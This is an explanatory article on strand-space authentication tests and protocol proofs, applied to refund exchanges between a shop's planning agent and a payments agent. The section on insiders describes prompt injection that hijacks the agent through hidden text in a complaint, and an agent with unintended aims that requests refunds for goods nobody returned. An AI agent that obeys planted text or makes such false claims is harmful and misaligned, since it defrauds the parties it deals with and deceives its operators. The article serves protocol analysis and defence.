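# Authentication tests and insider AI agents: can strand-space proofs verify agent-to-agent authentication?

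## Authentication between AI agents and the attacker a protocol must withstand

Authentication is how one party to a communication establishes whom it is dealing with. Computers do this with cryptographic protocols, which are short, fixed sequences of messages that use encryption or signatures. Since the 1980s, researchers have proved mathematically what particular protocols achieve and under which assumptions. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, now deal with one another through such protocols, and one of them may be working against the others.

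Take a shop whose planning agent handles complaints, and a payment company whose payments agent moves money. The planning agent asks for a refund of 400 dollars on an order because, it says, the customer returned the goods. The payments agent must decide whom it is talking to before it pays. People use the word "authentication" loosely for any of four questions it might ask:

1. Did the shop's planning agent send this request, or did somebody else send it in that agent's name?
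2. Do both agents have the same conversation in mind, with the same partner, the same values and the same key for the messages that follow?
3. May the planning agent order a refund of this size on this account?
4. Did the customer in fact return the goods?

A cryptographic protocol can settle who sent the request and whether the two sides agree on the conversation, but whether to permit the request is a separate decision. *Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) gives the example of a file server that receives a request to delete a file. The server's decision depends partly on the client's identity, but the server also needs a rule about who may delete what. Even a perfectly authenticated agent can be wrong about the returned goods, or lie about them.

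Abadi distinguished two meanings of "who sent it": who is responsible for a message and who gets credit for it. Suppose A signs a fresh public key and then uses the matching private key to sign its messages to B. An attacker C can intercept the fresh key, sign it under C's own name and pass A's later messages along as C's. If B runs a contest with a prize for factoring a large number, C collects the prize for A's work. If B is a file server, C mostly gets blamed for A's requests. The payments agent needs responsibility more than credit, because someone must answer for the refund. A party can also take responsibility for messages that a delegate writes. Abadi compared this to letting a friend withdraw money from one's bank account, and an agent acting for a shop is in the same position as that friend.

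### Keys, signatures and nonces

In public-key encryption, each participant has a public key, which everyone can look up in a directory, and a private key, which stays with its owner. Anyone can encrypt a message to B with B's public key, but only the holder of B's private key can read it. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) wrote $E_X$ for encryption to user $X$ and $D_X$ for decryption by $X$, with $E_X D_X = D_X E_X = 1$, meaning that each operation undoes the other. This property also makes digital signatures possible. If B applies its private key to a message first, anyone can undo the operation with B's public key and so confirm that B performed it.

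Public-key operations are slow, so two participants normally use them only to agree on a session key, a shared secret that protects the messages of one conversation. They also need to tell a live reply from a recording, which they can do with a nonce, a fresh random value that a participant uses once. A reply that contains the nonce cannot have been recorded before the nonce was generated.

The Needham-Schroeder-Lowe protocol combines these pieces in three messages. *Authentication Tests* (Guttman and Thayer Fábrega, 2000) introduced the method of that name for proving that another party took part, with this protocol as its first example. Let A be the planning agent and B the payments agent, with public keys $K_A$ and $K_B$, and write $\{\ldots\}_K$ for encryption with key $K$.

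1. $A \to B:\ \{N_a, A\}_{K_B}$. The planning agent picks a nonce $N_a$ and sends it with its own name, so that only B can read them.
2. $B \to A:\ \{N_a, N_b, B\}_{K_A}$. The payments agent returns $N_a$, adds a nonce $N_b$ of its own and states its name.
3. $A \to B:\ \{N_b\}_{K_B}$. The planning agent returns $N_b$.

Both sides now hold $N_a$ and $N_b$ and can combine them into a session key that protects the refund request. Deployed agents mostly use standard web security mechanisms instead, but this protocol has only three messages, so it can be analyzed completely.

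### Strands and bundles

*Security Goals* (Guttman, 2001) drew an earlier version of this exchange, without B's name in the second message, with A's messages in a left column and B's in a right column. Guttman described the white space between the columns as one of the most important parts of the picture. A can see only the messages it sent and received, so it has to infer what must have happened in B's column from those messages and the rules of the protocol.

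The strand space model, which Thayer Fábrega, Herzog and Guttman introduced, makes this picture exact. A strand is one column, the sequence of messages that one participant sends and receives in one run of the protocol. With a plus sign for sending and a minus sign for receiving, the payments agent's strand is

$$\langle\, -\{N_a, A\}_{K_B},\ +\{N_a, N_b, B\}_{K_A},\ -\{N_b\}_{K_B} \,\rangle$$

Each entry is a node. An agent that handles fifty refunds in fifty separate runs has fifty strands. A regular strand belongs to a participant that follows the protocol exactly.

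The attacker also has strands, each of which performs one small operation: emit a known text, emit a key, join two messages, split a message, encrypt, or decrypt. A real attack combines several of these operations. The set $K_P$ contains the keys that the attacker can emit from the start, and the analyst chooses its contents based on an assumption about which keys the attacker would have in practice.

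A bundle is a set of strands, or initial parts of strands, with arrows for the messages that pass between them, and it represents one possible execution. It has to be finite, and three further conditions apply:

- Every message that a strand receives comes from exactly one sending node in the bundle. (A message that a strand sends may reach many strands or none.)
- If a bundle contains a node, it contains all the earlier nodes on that strand. Nobody starts in the middle.
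- The arrows never form a loop, so no event helps to cause itself.

Any non-empty set of nodes in a bundle therefore has at least one member with no other member before it. So if the attacker has a dangerous value, one can always look for the point where the attacker first got it.

The model describes nonces in terms of origination. A value originates at a node if the node sends a message containing it and no earlier node on the same strand contained it. It originates uniquely if this happens at exactly one node in the bundle. Unique origination idealises randomness. An attacker could guess $N_b$, and Guttman also drew that "attack", but treated it as too improbable for a protocol designer to worry about. A private key that nobody sends and that lies outside $K_P$ originates nowhere, because the key that encrypts a message does not count as part of the message's contents.

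An authentication goal can now take a fixed logical form. For every bundle, if certain origination assumptions hold and the bundle contains a given stretch of one participant's strand, then it also contains a given stretch of a matching regular strand. The payments agent's goal is that if B has completed all three steps, apparently with A, if $N_b$ originates uniquely and differs from $N_a$, and if A's private key is not in $K_P$, then A has completed a run with B with the same two nonces. The planning agent's goal is slightly weaker. It covers only the first two steps of B's strand, because the planning agent sends the last message and cannot tell whether it arrives.

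### How much the two sides agree on

Cremers, Mauw and de Vink (2006) observed that researchers have never settled on one meaning of authentication, and that the most popular candidate is agreement, which guarantees that two participants who complete a run hold the same values for it. The usual reference is Lowe (1997), *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*. *Property Specification*, a chapter of the manual for the automatic protocol checker Tamarin Prover, states Lowe's four levels in plain words. Here they are from the payments agent's side.

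| Level | What B may conclude on completing a run, apparently with A | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | A has previously been running the protocol | A was talking to a different agent |
| Weak agreement | A has been running it, apparently with B | A and B hold different values |
| Non-injective agreement | A also acted in the expected role and holds the same values | One run by A matches two runs by B |
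| Injective agreement | Each run that B completes has its own run by A | A asked for a refund it had no right to |

The difference between non-injective and injective agreement matters a lot when money is involved. If an attacker can record and replay the planning agent's messages, the payments agent may complete two runs and pay two refunds, even though every value agrees both times. Including a fresh value from B in the agreed data prevents this, because an old recording cannot contain it.

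In symbols, let $\mathrm{Commit}(B,A,t)@i$ mark the moment $i$ at which B finishes a run, apparently with A, on data $t$, and let $\mathrm{Running}(A,B,t)@j$ mark A's part in such a run at moment $j$. Injective agreement is the statement that for all $A$, $B$, $t$ and $i$

$$\mathrm{Commit}(B,A,t)@i \Rightarrow \exists j.\ \mathrm{Running}(A,B,t)@j \wedge j<i \wedge \neg\exists B',A',i'.\ \big(\mathrm{Commit}(B',A',t)@i' \wedge i'\neq i\big)$$

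Without the final clause, which forbids a second Commit on the same data, the statement defines non-injective agreement. Weak agreement also allows A's data to differ from $t$, and aliveness further allows A's intended partner to be someone other than B. Each level is strictly stronger than the one below it, since some protocol meets the weaker property but fails the stronger.

*Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, by Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, addresses a gap in the hierarchy. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, always authenticates the server but only optionally the client. If the client stays anonymous, the server cannot agree on the client's name, so weak agreement and every higher level fail even if both sides agree on all the data. The paper therefore defines one-way versions of non-injective and injective agreement, which omit the client's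 identity. A planning agent that opens an ordinary TLS connection to the payments agent gets this kind of one-way guarantee. The handshake gives the payments agent no comparable guarantee about the planning agent, so the payments agent needs a client certificate or some other credential to authenticate it.

### The attacker is also a user

Proofs of this kind hold against a standard opponent, the Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the network and can read, block, alter and send any message but cannot break the cryptography. This attacker can be an insider, though he is often pictured as an outsider intercepting messages between two honest parties. Dolev and Yao (1983) made three assumptions about their "saboteur": he can obtain any message that passes through the network; he is "a legitimate user of the network", and so can start a conversation with anyone; and he will have the chance to be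 the receiver in a conversation with any user. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) had also allowed that the saboteur may be a legitimate user.

In Dolev and Yao's first example, A wants to send B a secret $M$. A sends the name A, the ciphertext $E_B(M)$ and the name B, and B acknowledges by sending $M$ back encrypted to A. The saboteur Z intercepts A's message, replaces the sender's name with Z and forwards it. B follows the protocol and replies to Z with $E_Z(M)$, which Z decrypts. The attack depends on Z being a member of the network with a key in the public directory, because otherwise B would have no key for encrypting the reply. Dolev and Yao proved that the protocol becomes secure if each sender's name is encrypted together with $M$. They also showed that adding another layer of encryption to the repaired protocol makes it breakable again, which is a reason to rely on proofs rather than intuition.

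The strand model represents the attacker's membership through $K_P$. Guttman's attacker may use public keys, stolen keys, keys taken from messages and secret keys that the attacker obtained legitimately. Treating the attacker as an outsider once had some basis. Guttman reports Dieter Gollmann's point that Needham and Schroeder, who published the original version of the three-message exchange in 1978, assumed that anyone a participant might want to talk to was trustworthy. Guttman replied that nobody could reasonably assume this on an open network.

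### A2A and MCP

AI agents from different companies interact on open networks mainly through two standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, so developers don't have to write a separate connector for each pairing of model and tool. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. A client agent reads a remote agent's Agent Card, which lists its identity, skills, address and accepted credentials, then authenticates and hands over a task. The client does not see how the remote agent reasons or which tools it calls. A planning agent might look up an order through MCP and pass the billing to another company's agent through A2A. More than 50 technology companies, including Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, endorsed A2A within months, and the Linux Foundation took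 over its governance in June 2025. These endorsements are a poor measure of how much agents use A2A. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) described the protocol as rapidly emerging and expected it to underpin critical work in finance, health care and government soon, which suggests that much of that use still lay ahead.

### Three ways to be an insider

An insider agent holds valid credentials and acts against the other participants. The simplest way to get such credentials is to copy a key, such as the planning agent's private key, from a badly secured server. The attacker can then run the protocol in the planning agent's name from anywhere. Formally, the key is now in $K_P$, so the payments agent's goal, which assumed it was not, no longer applies. Guttman called such assumptions unavoidable, because B can have no assurance that A has done anything if the attacker holds A's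 long-term key.

An agent can also act against its partners while its keys remain secret. Language models read instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hijack an agent by planting text in an email or a web page that the agent takes as a command. This is called prompt injection. Suppose a customer's complaint contains hidden text telling the planning agent to request a refund to a different account. The agent's software then carries out the three-message exchange correctly. On a plain reading of the definitions, its strand is regular, and B's conclusion that A took part is true. In the Tamarin manual, an "honest" agent is one whose keys nobody has compromised, which includes the hijacked agent. If the planted text instead gets the agent to use its private key in ways the protocol does not allow, for instance to decrypt a message and hand the contents to a stranger,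 its behaviour is no longer regular, even though the key never left the server. The cautious course is then to count the key as the attacker's. Guttman did this with a participant who decides to misbehave, placing that participant's private key in $K_P$.

Finally, an agent may act as an adversary without any outside attacker. Its training may have given it aims its operators did not intend, or its operators' interests may conflict with those of the agents it deals with. Lotfi and colleagues centered their analysis of A2A on a similar adversary, which is fully authenticated and breaks no rule of the specification. For example, a planning agent that has learned to close complaints quickly might request refunds for goods that nobody returned. It would still keep its keys safe, send every message in the right order and reach injective agreement with the payments agent on each false claim.

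## How authentication tests prove that the other party took part

Suppose the payments agent encrypts a fresh nonce so that only the planning agent's private key can decrypt it, and later receives the nonce outside that encryption. Someone must have decrypted it, and if the attacker does not have the key, it was a participant following the protocol. Guttman and Thayer Fábrega called a message pattern that supports this inference an authentication test, and presented three theorems about such patterns at a conference in May 2000. *Authentication Tests and the Structure of Bundles* (Guttman and Thayer Fábrega, 2000) proves the theorems.

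Protocol analysis is hard partly because an attacker can act in so many orders. These theorems let the analyst examine only what regular participants do in each role, instead of considering every order.

### What the attacker can build

The proofs rest on an exact list of the attacker's operations. Write $g\,h$ for the message that joins $g$ and $h$, and $K^{-1}$ for the key that undoes encryption with $K$. The inverse of a public key is the matching private key. A symmetric key, which both sides share, is its own inverse. Every attacker strand has one of six forms:

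| Operation | Strand |
|---|---|
| Emit a text $t$ | $\langle +t \rangle$ |
| Emit a key $K$ in $K_P$ | $\langle +K \rangle$ |
| Join two messages | $\langle -g,\ -h,\ +g\,h \rangle$ |
| Split a message | $\langle -g\,h,\ +g,\ +h \rangle$ |
| Encrypt | $\langle -K,\ -h,\ +\{h\}_K \rangle$ |
| Decrypt | $\langle -K^{-1},\ -\{h\}_K,\ +h \rangle$ |

The encrypting and decrypting strands must receive their keys from another strand, so the attacker can use only keys in $K_P$ and keys he has learned from messages. Another assumption of the model is that two messages are equal only if they have the same structure and parts, so a ciphertext never equals a nonce or a ciphertext made from a different message or key.

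An attacker gains nothing by encrypting a message and then decrypting it again. Guttman and Thayer Fàbrega proved that one can remove all such detours from a bundle without changing what the regular participants send and receive. The resulting bundle is in normal form, which means that wherever a message passes through a series of attacker strands, the attacker takes it apart before building anything new. Restricting him to this order doesn't reduce what he can achieve.

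Joining messages doesn't protect them, because the attacker can always split them again. Authentication tests therefore use the components of a message, which are the single values and encrypted units obtained by splitting alone. The message $A\ N_a\ \{N_b\}_K$ has three components. A component is new at a node if no earlier node on the same strand had it as a component, even if it appeared earlier inside an encryption. When a regular participant sends an old value in a new component, it has performed a cryptographic operation on that value.

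### Which keys the attacker can get

A protocol can leak keys by sending them under weak protection, so the method needs a way to calculate which keys are in danger. The set $\mathsf{P}$ of penetrable keys grows in stages:

- $\mathsf{P}_0 = K_P$, the keys the attacker holds at the start.
- $\mathsf{P}_{i+1}$ contains $\mathsf{P}_i$ and also every key $K$ that some regular strand sends in a new component where the decryption key for each encryption around $K$ is already in $\mathsf{P}_i$.
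- $\mathsf{P}$ is the union of all the stages.

$\mathsf{P}$ contains every key that the attacker obtains in any bundle. It may also contain keys that the attacker can never obtain, because the strand that would expose a key may never be able to run.

Safe keys are defined similarly. A key outside $K_P$ is in $\mathsf{S}_0$ if no regular participant ever sends it in a new component. It is in $\mathsf{S}_{i+1}$ if regular participants send it in new components only inside an encryption whose decryption key is in $\mathsf{S}_i$. A key is safe if it belongs to any of these sets. No key is both safe and penetrable, though some strand spaces contain keys that are neither.

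Proofs need few stages in practice. Participants in Needham-Schroeder-Lowe never send a key, so every key outside $K_P$ is in $\mathsf{S}_0$, and $\mathsf{P}$ is $K_P$. If a server generates a session key and sends it only encrypted under two uncompromised long-term keys, the session key is in $\mathsf{S}_1$. A protocol in which one participant decrypts the session key and re-encrypts it for another may need $\mathsf{S}_2$. The analysis takes $K_P$ as given, so it can show that the protocol does not reveal a key, but not that nobody has copied the key from a badly secured server.

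### The three tests

Let $a$ be a value such as a nonce. An encrypted unit $t = \{h\}_K$ is a test component for $a$ in a node $n$ if it meets two conditions:

1. $t$ contains $a$ and is a component of $n$.
2. $t$ is not a proper part of a component of any regular node.

The second condition applies to the whole protocol, not just the node $n$. If $t$ could also appear inside a larger encrypted unit, an attacker might put $t$ in such a unit and send it to a regular participant, who would unknowingly process $t$ and send back something useful to the attacker.

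In an outgoing test, $a$ goes out encrypted and has to come back in another form. A participant sends $a$ at node $n$ and receives it at a later node $n'$ of the same strand. The hypotheses are that

- $a$ originates uniquely at $n$, where it occurs in $t = \{h\}_K$ and in no other component;
- $t$ is a test component for $a$ in $n$;
- the decryption key $K^{-1}$ is not in $\mathsf{P}$; and
- $a$ arrives at $n'$ in a new component.

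It follows that the bundle contains two regular nodes $m$ and $m'$ on one strand, where $m$ receives $t$ and $m'$ later sends $a$ in a new component. The theorem also covers the case where $a$ occurs in $m'$ only in a component $t_1 = \{h_1\}_{K_1}$, $t_1$ is never a proper part of a regular component, and $K_1^{-1}$ is not in $\mathsf{P}$. In that case, there is also a regular node that receives $t_1$.

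The proof traces $a$ through a bundle in normal form. Since $a$ leaves $n$ inside $t$ and arrives at $n'$ in a different component, some step must be the first to change the component containing $a$. Suppose the attacker takes that step. He can produce new components only by decrypting or encrypting. He cannot decrypt $t$ because he cannot have $K^{-1}$. If he encrypts $t$ inside something larger, he only builds up from there until the message reaches a regular participant, who then receives $t$ as a proper part of a component. The second condition forbids this, so a regular participant must take the first step.

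In an incoming test, by contrast, the value $a$ may be sent unencrypted but must come back encrypted. Again $a$ originates uniquely at $n$, a new component $t' = \{h\}_K$ is a test component for $a$ in $n'$, and the *encryption* key $K$ is not in $\mathsf{P}$. The theorem then gives regular nodes $m$ and $m'$ on one strand, such that $m$ receives $a$ and $m'$ sends $t'$. The proof is based on the last step that changes the component containing $a$. An attacker who made $t'$ by encrypting would need $K$. An attacker who got $t'$ by decrypting a larger unit would have been taking messages apart since the last regular participant sent something, so that participant must have sent $t'$ as a proper part of a component.

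The unsolicited test needs only one node, where a participant receives $t = \{h\}_K$ without having sent a challenge. If $t$ is a test component and $K$ is not in $\mathsf{P}$, then some regular node sent $t$ as a component. This is because $t$ must originate somewhere, and the attacker can originate it only by encrypting with $K$.

The choice of test depends on the cryptography. An outgoing test suits a nonce that must stay secret, and $K$ is then the intended partner's public key. An incoming test suits a nonce that can be public, which the partner signs with its private key $K$ to prove its presence. An incoming test with signatures would not work for Needham-Schroeder-Lowe. It would show that B had responded, but it would also reveal $N_a$, and the two sides want to compute a session key from the nonces. With symmetric keys, the same pair of nodes is often both an outgoing and an incoming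 test. A server that hands out session keys can authenticate the clients that request them only through unsolicited tests.

Outgoing and incoming tests also show that $n$ comes before $m$, $m$ before $m'$, and $m'$ before $n'$. Guttman (2003), in *Authentication Tests and Disjoint Encryption*, used this order to measure how recent an event is. If the payments agent's software abandons any run after 30 seconds, a completed test shows that the planning agent acted within the last 30 seconds. An unsolicited test gives no such bound, so a signed refund request that lacks a nonce from the payments agent could be a recording from last year.

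### The proof for Needham-Schroeder-Lowe

The planning agent A sends $\{N_a, A\}_{K_B}$ to the payments agent B, B replies with $\{N_a, N_b, B\}_{K_A}$, and A answers with $\{N_b\}_{K_B}$. For a completed run, the guarantee for B, the responder, assumes as before that A's private key $K_A^{-1}$ is not in $K_P$ and that $N_b$ originates uniquely and differs from $N_a$. A background assumption is that no two participants have the same public key.

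1. B sends $N_b$ for the first time in its second step. This uses $N_b \neq N_a$, since B has already received $N_a$. By unique origination, $N_b$ originates nowhere else.
2. The unit $\{N_a, N_b, B\}_{K_A}$ is a test component for $N_b$, because no regular participant ever handles one encryption inside another. Its decryption key $K_A^{-1}$ is not in $K_P$, and in this protocol $\mathsf{P} = K_P$.
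3. In its third step B receives $N_b$ in the new component $\{N_b\}_{K_B}$. So B's second and third steps are an outgoing test for $N_b$.
4. By the theorem, some regular strand received $\{N_a, N_b, B\}_{K_A}$ and then sent $N_b$ in a new component. Only an initiator, in its second step, receives a unit with two nonces and a name. The strand is therefore an initiator's, and it has reached its third step.
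5. The contents of the unit fix everything about that strand. The key $K_A$ identifies A, and the rest gives $N_a$, $N_b$ and the intended partner B.

So A completed a run as initiator with B and holds the same two nonces. The proof required checking only whether the attacker has $K_A^{-1}$, not what else he might do.

The last step of the proof relies on B's name in the second message. The original 1978 protocol omitted the name and sent $\{N_a, N_b\}_{K_A}$. The first four steps still hold for that version, but the fifth shows only that A acted as initiator with nonces $N_a$ and $N_b$ and some partner $B'$, who may not be B. The attack Lowe published in 1995 exploits this gap, with the attacker as $B'$. The payments agent would know that the planning agent was active, but not that the planning agent meant to deal with the payments agent.

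Unique origination also implies injective agreement, meaning that each run B completes has its own run by A. Two responder runs cannot hold the same $N_b$, because $N_b$ would then originate twice. If the payments agent's random number generator repeats a value used as $N_b$, unique origination fails and the proof no longer establishes injective agreement.

The initiator's guarantee needs more. Suppose A has completed its three steps, $N_a$ originates uniquely, and *neither* $K_A^{-1}$ nor $K_B^{-1}$ is in $K_P$.

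1. A's first two steps are an outgoing test for $N_a$ in $\{N_a, A\}_{K_B}$. This uses the assumption about B's private key.
2. By the first part of the theorem, a regular strand received that unit and sent $N_a$ on in a new component. Only a responder does this, so B has taken its first two steps, with A's name, $N_a$ and some second nonce $N$.
3. It remains to show that $N$ is the $N_b$ that A received. B sent $N_a$ only in $\{N_a, N, B\}_{K_A}$, and the attacker cannot open that unit because $K_A^{-1}$ is not in $K_P$. By the second part of the theorem, a regular node received it.
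4. Only an initiator's second step receives such a unit, and that initiator must have originated $N_a$ in its first step. Since $N_a$ originates uniquely, this initiator strand is A's own strand. So $N = N_b$.

The proof assumes that A's private key is secret because an attacker who had it could decrypt B's real reply and learn $N_a$. Anyone can encrypt with the public key $K_A$, so only the secrecy of $N_a$ stops the attacker from composing his own reply with a different second nonce.

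B's guarantee does not require B's own private key to be secret, so the payments agent learns that the planning agent took part even if someone has stolen the payments agent's private key. In that case, however, the payments agent could not rely on the session key being secret. A sends $N_b$ back encrypted under $K_B$, so anyone who holds $K_B^{-1}$ can read it. In slides for a March 2002 lecture, Guttman, Thayer, Herzog and Zuck stated the secrecy of $N_b$ as a separate goal that assumes both private keys are uncompromised.

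### Otway-Rees: both take part, with perhaps different keys

Proving that the other party took part does not always prove that the two parties share a key. The Otway-Rees protocol, published in 1987, is an example. A shares a long-term symmetric key $K_{AS}$ with a server S, B shares another, $K_{BS}$, with S, and both want S to give them a session key $K$. $M$ is a number that identifies the round.

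1. $A \to B:\ M\,A\,B\ \{N_a\,M\,A\,B\}_{K_{AS}}$
2. $B \to S:\ M\,A\,B\ \{N_a\,M\,A\,B\}_{K_{AS}}\ \{N_b\,M\,A\,B\}_{K_{BS}}$
3. $S \to B:\ M\ \{N_a\,K\}_{K_{AS}}\ \{N_b\,K\}_{K_{BS}}$
4. $B \to A:\ M\ \{N_a\,K\}_{K_{AS}}$

B cannot read the parts encrypted under $K_{AS}$ and passes them along. The proof assumes that A and B are different participants and that neither long-term key is in $K_P$. The server receives two unsolicited tests in the second message, which show that A and B each sent a request for this round. A's two steps form an outgoing test for $N_a$. Only a server strand transforms $\{N_a\,M\,A\,B\}_{K_{AS}}$, so a server run exists with A's values, including the key $K$ that A received. B has the same kind of outgoing test for $N_b$. A can therefore infer indirectly that B took part, because the server run that A's test establishes includes a request from B.

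Guttman and Thayer Fábrega remarked that the protocol achieves no authentication beyond these results. A's test proves that a server run issued A's key, and B's test proves that a server run issued B's key, but nothing makes these the same run. A server that answers one request twice generates two session keys, and A could receive the first and B the second. Thayer Fábrega, Herzog and Guttman had already noted this gap in 1999. Both keys stay secret from an attacker, but the two sides can finish the protocol unable to read each other's messages. No method of proof could show that the keys match, because the protocol does not ensure that they do.

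The condition that A and B differ is also necessary. If a request names B as both parties, the server's two unsolicited tests have the same form, and a single encrypted unit from B can satisfy both. The server then acts as if an initiator exists when there is none. Guttman and Thayer Fàbrega credited this attack to Michael Goldsmith.

In the redesigned protocol, the keys match. Clients send their requests unencrypted, which suits participants with little computing power, and all the authentication comes from incoming tests. The constants $c_I$ and $c_R$ distinguish the initiator's units from the responder's.

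1. $A \to B:\ A\,N_a$
2. $B \to S:\ A\,N_a\,B\,N_b$
3. $S \to B:\ \{c_I\,N_a\,B\,K\}_{K_A}\ \{c_R\,N_b\,A\,K\}_{K_B}$
4. $B \to A:\ \{c_I\,N_a\,B\,K\}_{K_A}\ \{c_I\,N_a\}_K\ N_b$
5. $A \to B:\ \{c_R\,N_b\}_K$

Here $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the keys that A and B share with the server. A's first incoming test shows that the server generated $K$ for A and B in this run. Its second test, on $\{c_I\,N_a\}_K$, shows that B has used the same $K$. B has a matching pair of tests for $N_b$. The server gets no such guarantee, because nothing in the unencrypted request lets it authenticate anyone, so it may issue keys to clients that never asked for any.

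### Neuman-Stubblebine: a guarantee that disappears

All the proofs so far contain a step of the form "only this role sends such a unit". That step depends on knowing every protocol in which the keys are in use. In the Neuman-Stubblebine protocol of 1993, a client A and a service B get a session key from a server, and A also gets a ticket that it can use again later. The first part runs as follows, with $t_b$ a time value chosen by B:

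1. $A \to B:\ A\,N_a$
2. $B \to S:\ B\ \{A\,N_a\,t_b\}_{K_{BS}}\ N_b$
3. $S \to A:\ \{B\,N_a\,K\,t_b\}_{K_{AS}}\ \{A\,K\,t_b\}_{K_{BS}}\ N_b$
4. $A \to B:\ \{A\,K\,t_b\}_{K_{BS}}\ \{N_b\}_K$

On its own, this part gives B a sound guarantee. The ticket $\{A\,K\,t_b\}_{K_{BS}}$ is an unsolicited test, so the server issued $K$ for A and B, and $K$ is safe. B sent $N_b$ unencrypted and got back $\{N_b\}_K$, which is an incoming test. In the first part, only an initiator that holds $K$ sends a unit of that form. The server never issues the same key twice, so that initiator must have received $K$ from the server run that issued B's ticket. The initiator is therefore A, and its intended partner is B.

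The second part lets A return later with the old ticket, without troubling the server:

1. $A \to B:\ N_a'\ \{A\,K\,t_b\}_{K_{BS}}$
2. $B \to A:\ N_b'\ \{N_a'\}_K$
3. $A \to B:\ \{N_b'\}_K$

In the second part, B uses $K$ to encrypt any challenge it receives. An attacker can start the first part in A's name, intercept the server's reply, take the ticket from it and open a run of the second part with B, using B's own $N_b$ as the challenge. B answers with $\{N_b\}_K$, and the attacker passes it back to complete the first part. B then believes it has authenticated A, which never sent a message. The attacker doesn't need to break any encryption, because the step "only an initiator sends such a unit" is false once both parts are in use. A's guarantee still holds, because nobody in the second part creates a unit of the form $\{B\,N_a\,K\,t_b\}_{K_{AS}}$.

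### When protocols can share keys

Guttman and Thayer Fábrega (2000), in *Protocol Independence through Disjoint Encryption*, gave a general condition that prevents such failures. Call the protocol whose guarantees one cares about the primary protocol, and everything else that participants run the secondary protocol. The simplest version of the condition is that no encrypted unit ever appears in messages of both. This would be too strict, since it would stop a second protocol from accepting certificates or tickets issued by the first. The exact condition, disjoint encryption, allows such uses and has two halves:

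- Outbound: if a secondary strand receives an encrypted unit that the primary protocol also sends, and the unit contains a private value, the strand never later sends that value in a new component. (A value is private if it never originates on a secondary strand or with the attacker.)
- Inbound: a secondary strand never sends, in a new component, an encrypted unit that also occurs in a message that a primary strand receives. It may pass such a unit along as it received it.

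The theorem is that under disjoint encryption the primary protocol is independent of the secondary one. For every bundle that mixes the two, another bundle has the same primary nodes and no secondary nodes. So any attack on the primary protocol's authentication or secrecy that works in the mixture also works against the primary protocol alone. The theorem assumes that the attacker can emit any basic value that originates in the secondary protocol. This assumption is harmless because the primary protocol never relied on those values.

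The proof concerns paths from a message sent in the secondary protocol to a message received in the primary one. Along such a path, the attacker must carry over either a basic value or an encrypted unit. Outbound disjointness ensures that the attacker could have supplied any basic value himself, and inbound disjointness rules out a useful encrypted unit. One can therefore reroute the bundle until no such path is left, then delete the secondary strands. This result protects only the primary protocol. Protecting the secondary protocol as well requires checking the condition again with the roles exchanged.

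Neuman-Stubblebine fails the inbound half of the condition because the second part creates units $\{N\}_K$ that the first part accepts. In a small repair, B answers with $\{N_a'\,N_b'\}_K$ instead of $\{N_a'\}_K$, and A closes with $\{A\,N_b'\}_K$. The ticket is then the only encrypted unit that both parts handle, so the theorem applies.

Two protocols that share no keys are always independent, but separate keys for every purpose can be burdensome. It is easier to put a label with the protocol's name inside every encryption. Guttman used such labels in 2003 to design a payment protocol for a customer, a merchant and a bank. He built it from six two-party exchanges, proved each one with authentication tests, and labelled their messages so that the proofs would still hold when the exchanges were combined. He reported that the design had taken less than three weeks. A participant signs its partner's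 nonce together with a hash of the transaction data. The partner can later show this signature to a third party as evidence, by an unsolicited test, that the signer received and approved the transaction.

Checking a protocol in isolation is never enough if its keys have other uses. In *Cryptographic Protocol Composition via the Authentication Tests*, Guttman points out that every protocol's goals can be undermined by some second protocol, and then proposes a stronger criterion for safe combinations. This suggests that a proof about the planning agent's refund protocol applies to a real deployment only if someone has also examined everything else the agent does with the same key.

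### Five questions for a protocol designer

Guttman and Thayer Fàbrega suggested designing protocols backwards from the tests, by choosing a test for each goal and then making sure that exactly one regular role can satisfy it. A finished design has to pass five questions. The required answers are in brackets.

1. Are the keys that the tests rely on outside $\mathsf{P}$? These are the decryption keys for outgoing tests and the encryption keys for incoming and unsolicited ones. (Yes.)
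2. Is any test component a proper part of a component of some regular node? (No.)
3. Do two different kinds of regular step ever transform the same outgoing component, or produce the same incoming one? (No.)
4. Do the values inside the test components determine all the values on which the two sides should agree? (Yes.)
5. Does every value that should stay secret always travel under at least one key whose decryption key is not penetrable? (Yes.)

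The first two questions determine whether the theorems apply. The third and fourth determine whether the regular strand that the theorem provides is the one the designer wanted. Neuman-Stubblebine with its second part fails the third question, the original Needham-Schroeder protocol fails the fourth, and the Woo-Lam protocol, from the early 1990s, fails both. In such cases the protocol offers what the paper calls an unintended service, a transformation that honest participants will perform for anyone and that an attacker can exploit. The paper recommends that designers look for unintended services even if they use no formal method.

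The authentication tests are mechanical enough for a computer to apply. Perrig and Song added them to Athena, an automatic protocol checker based on strand spaces, and used it to filter the output of a program that generates candidate protocols. In one two-hour run, Athena examined 11,000 candidates and kept five.

### The strengthened tests of 2007

The theorems of 2000 are sound, but they do not cover every correct protocol. They exclude test components that occur inside larger encryptions, and each test follows a value out of only one encrypted unit. In 2007 Doghmi, Guttman and Thayer, in *Completeness of the Authentication Tests*, removed both limits by following a value out of any set $S$ of encrypted units. A value occurs only within $S$ in a message if every occurrence of it lies inside a member of $S$. If the value later appears outside those units, it has exited $S$.

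For the new outgoing test, suppose that a basic value $a$ originates uniquely at a regular node, inside $S$, and has exited $S$ by the time some node $n_1$ handles it. Then one of two things happened before $n_1$:

- the decryption key for some unit in $S$ became available to the attacker; or
- a regular participant sent the message that took $a$ out of $S$. If this participant's strand is not the one where $a$ originated, it had received $a$ first.

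The new incoming test follows an encrypted unit $t = \{t_0\}_K$ instead of a basic value. If $t$ occurs outside $S$ at $n_1$, then either the attacker had $K$ or the decryption key for a unit in $S$ that directly encrypts $t$, or a regular participant sent the message in which $t$ first occurred outside $S$. When $S$ is empty, the test covers the common case in which $t$ had not existed before.

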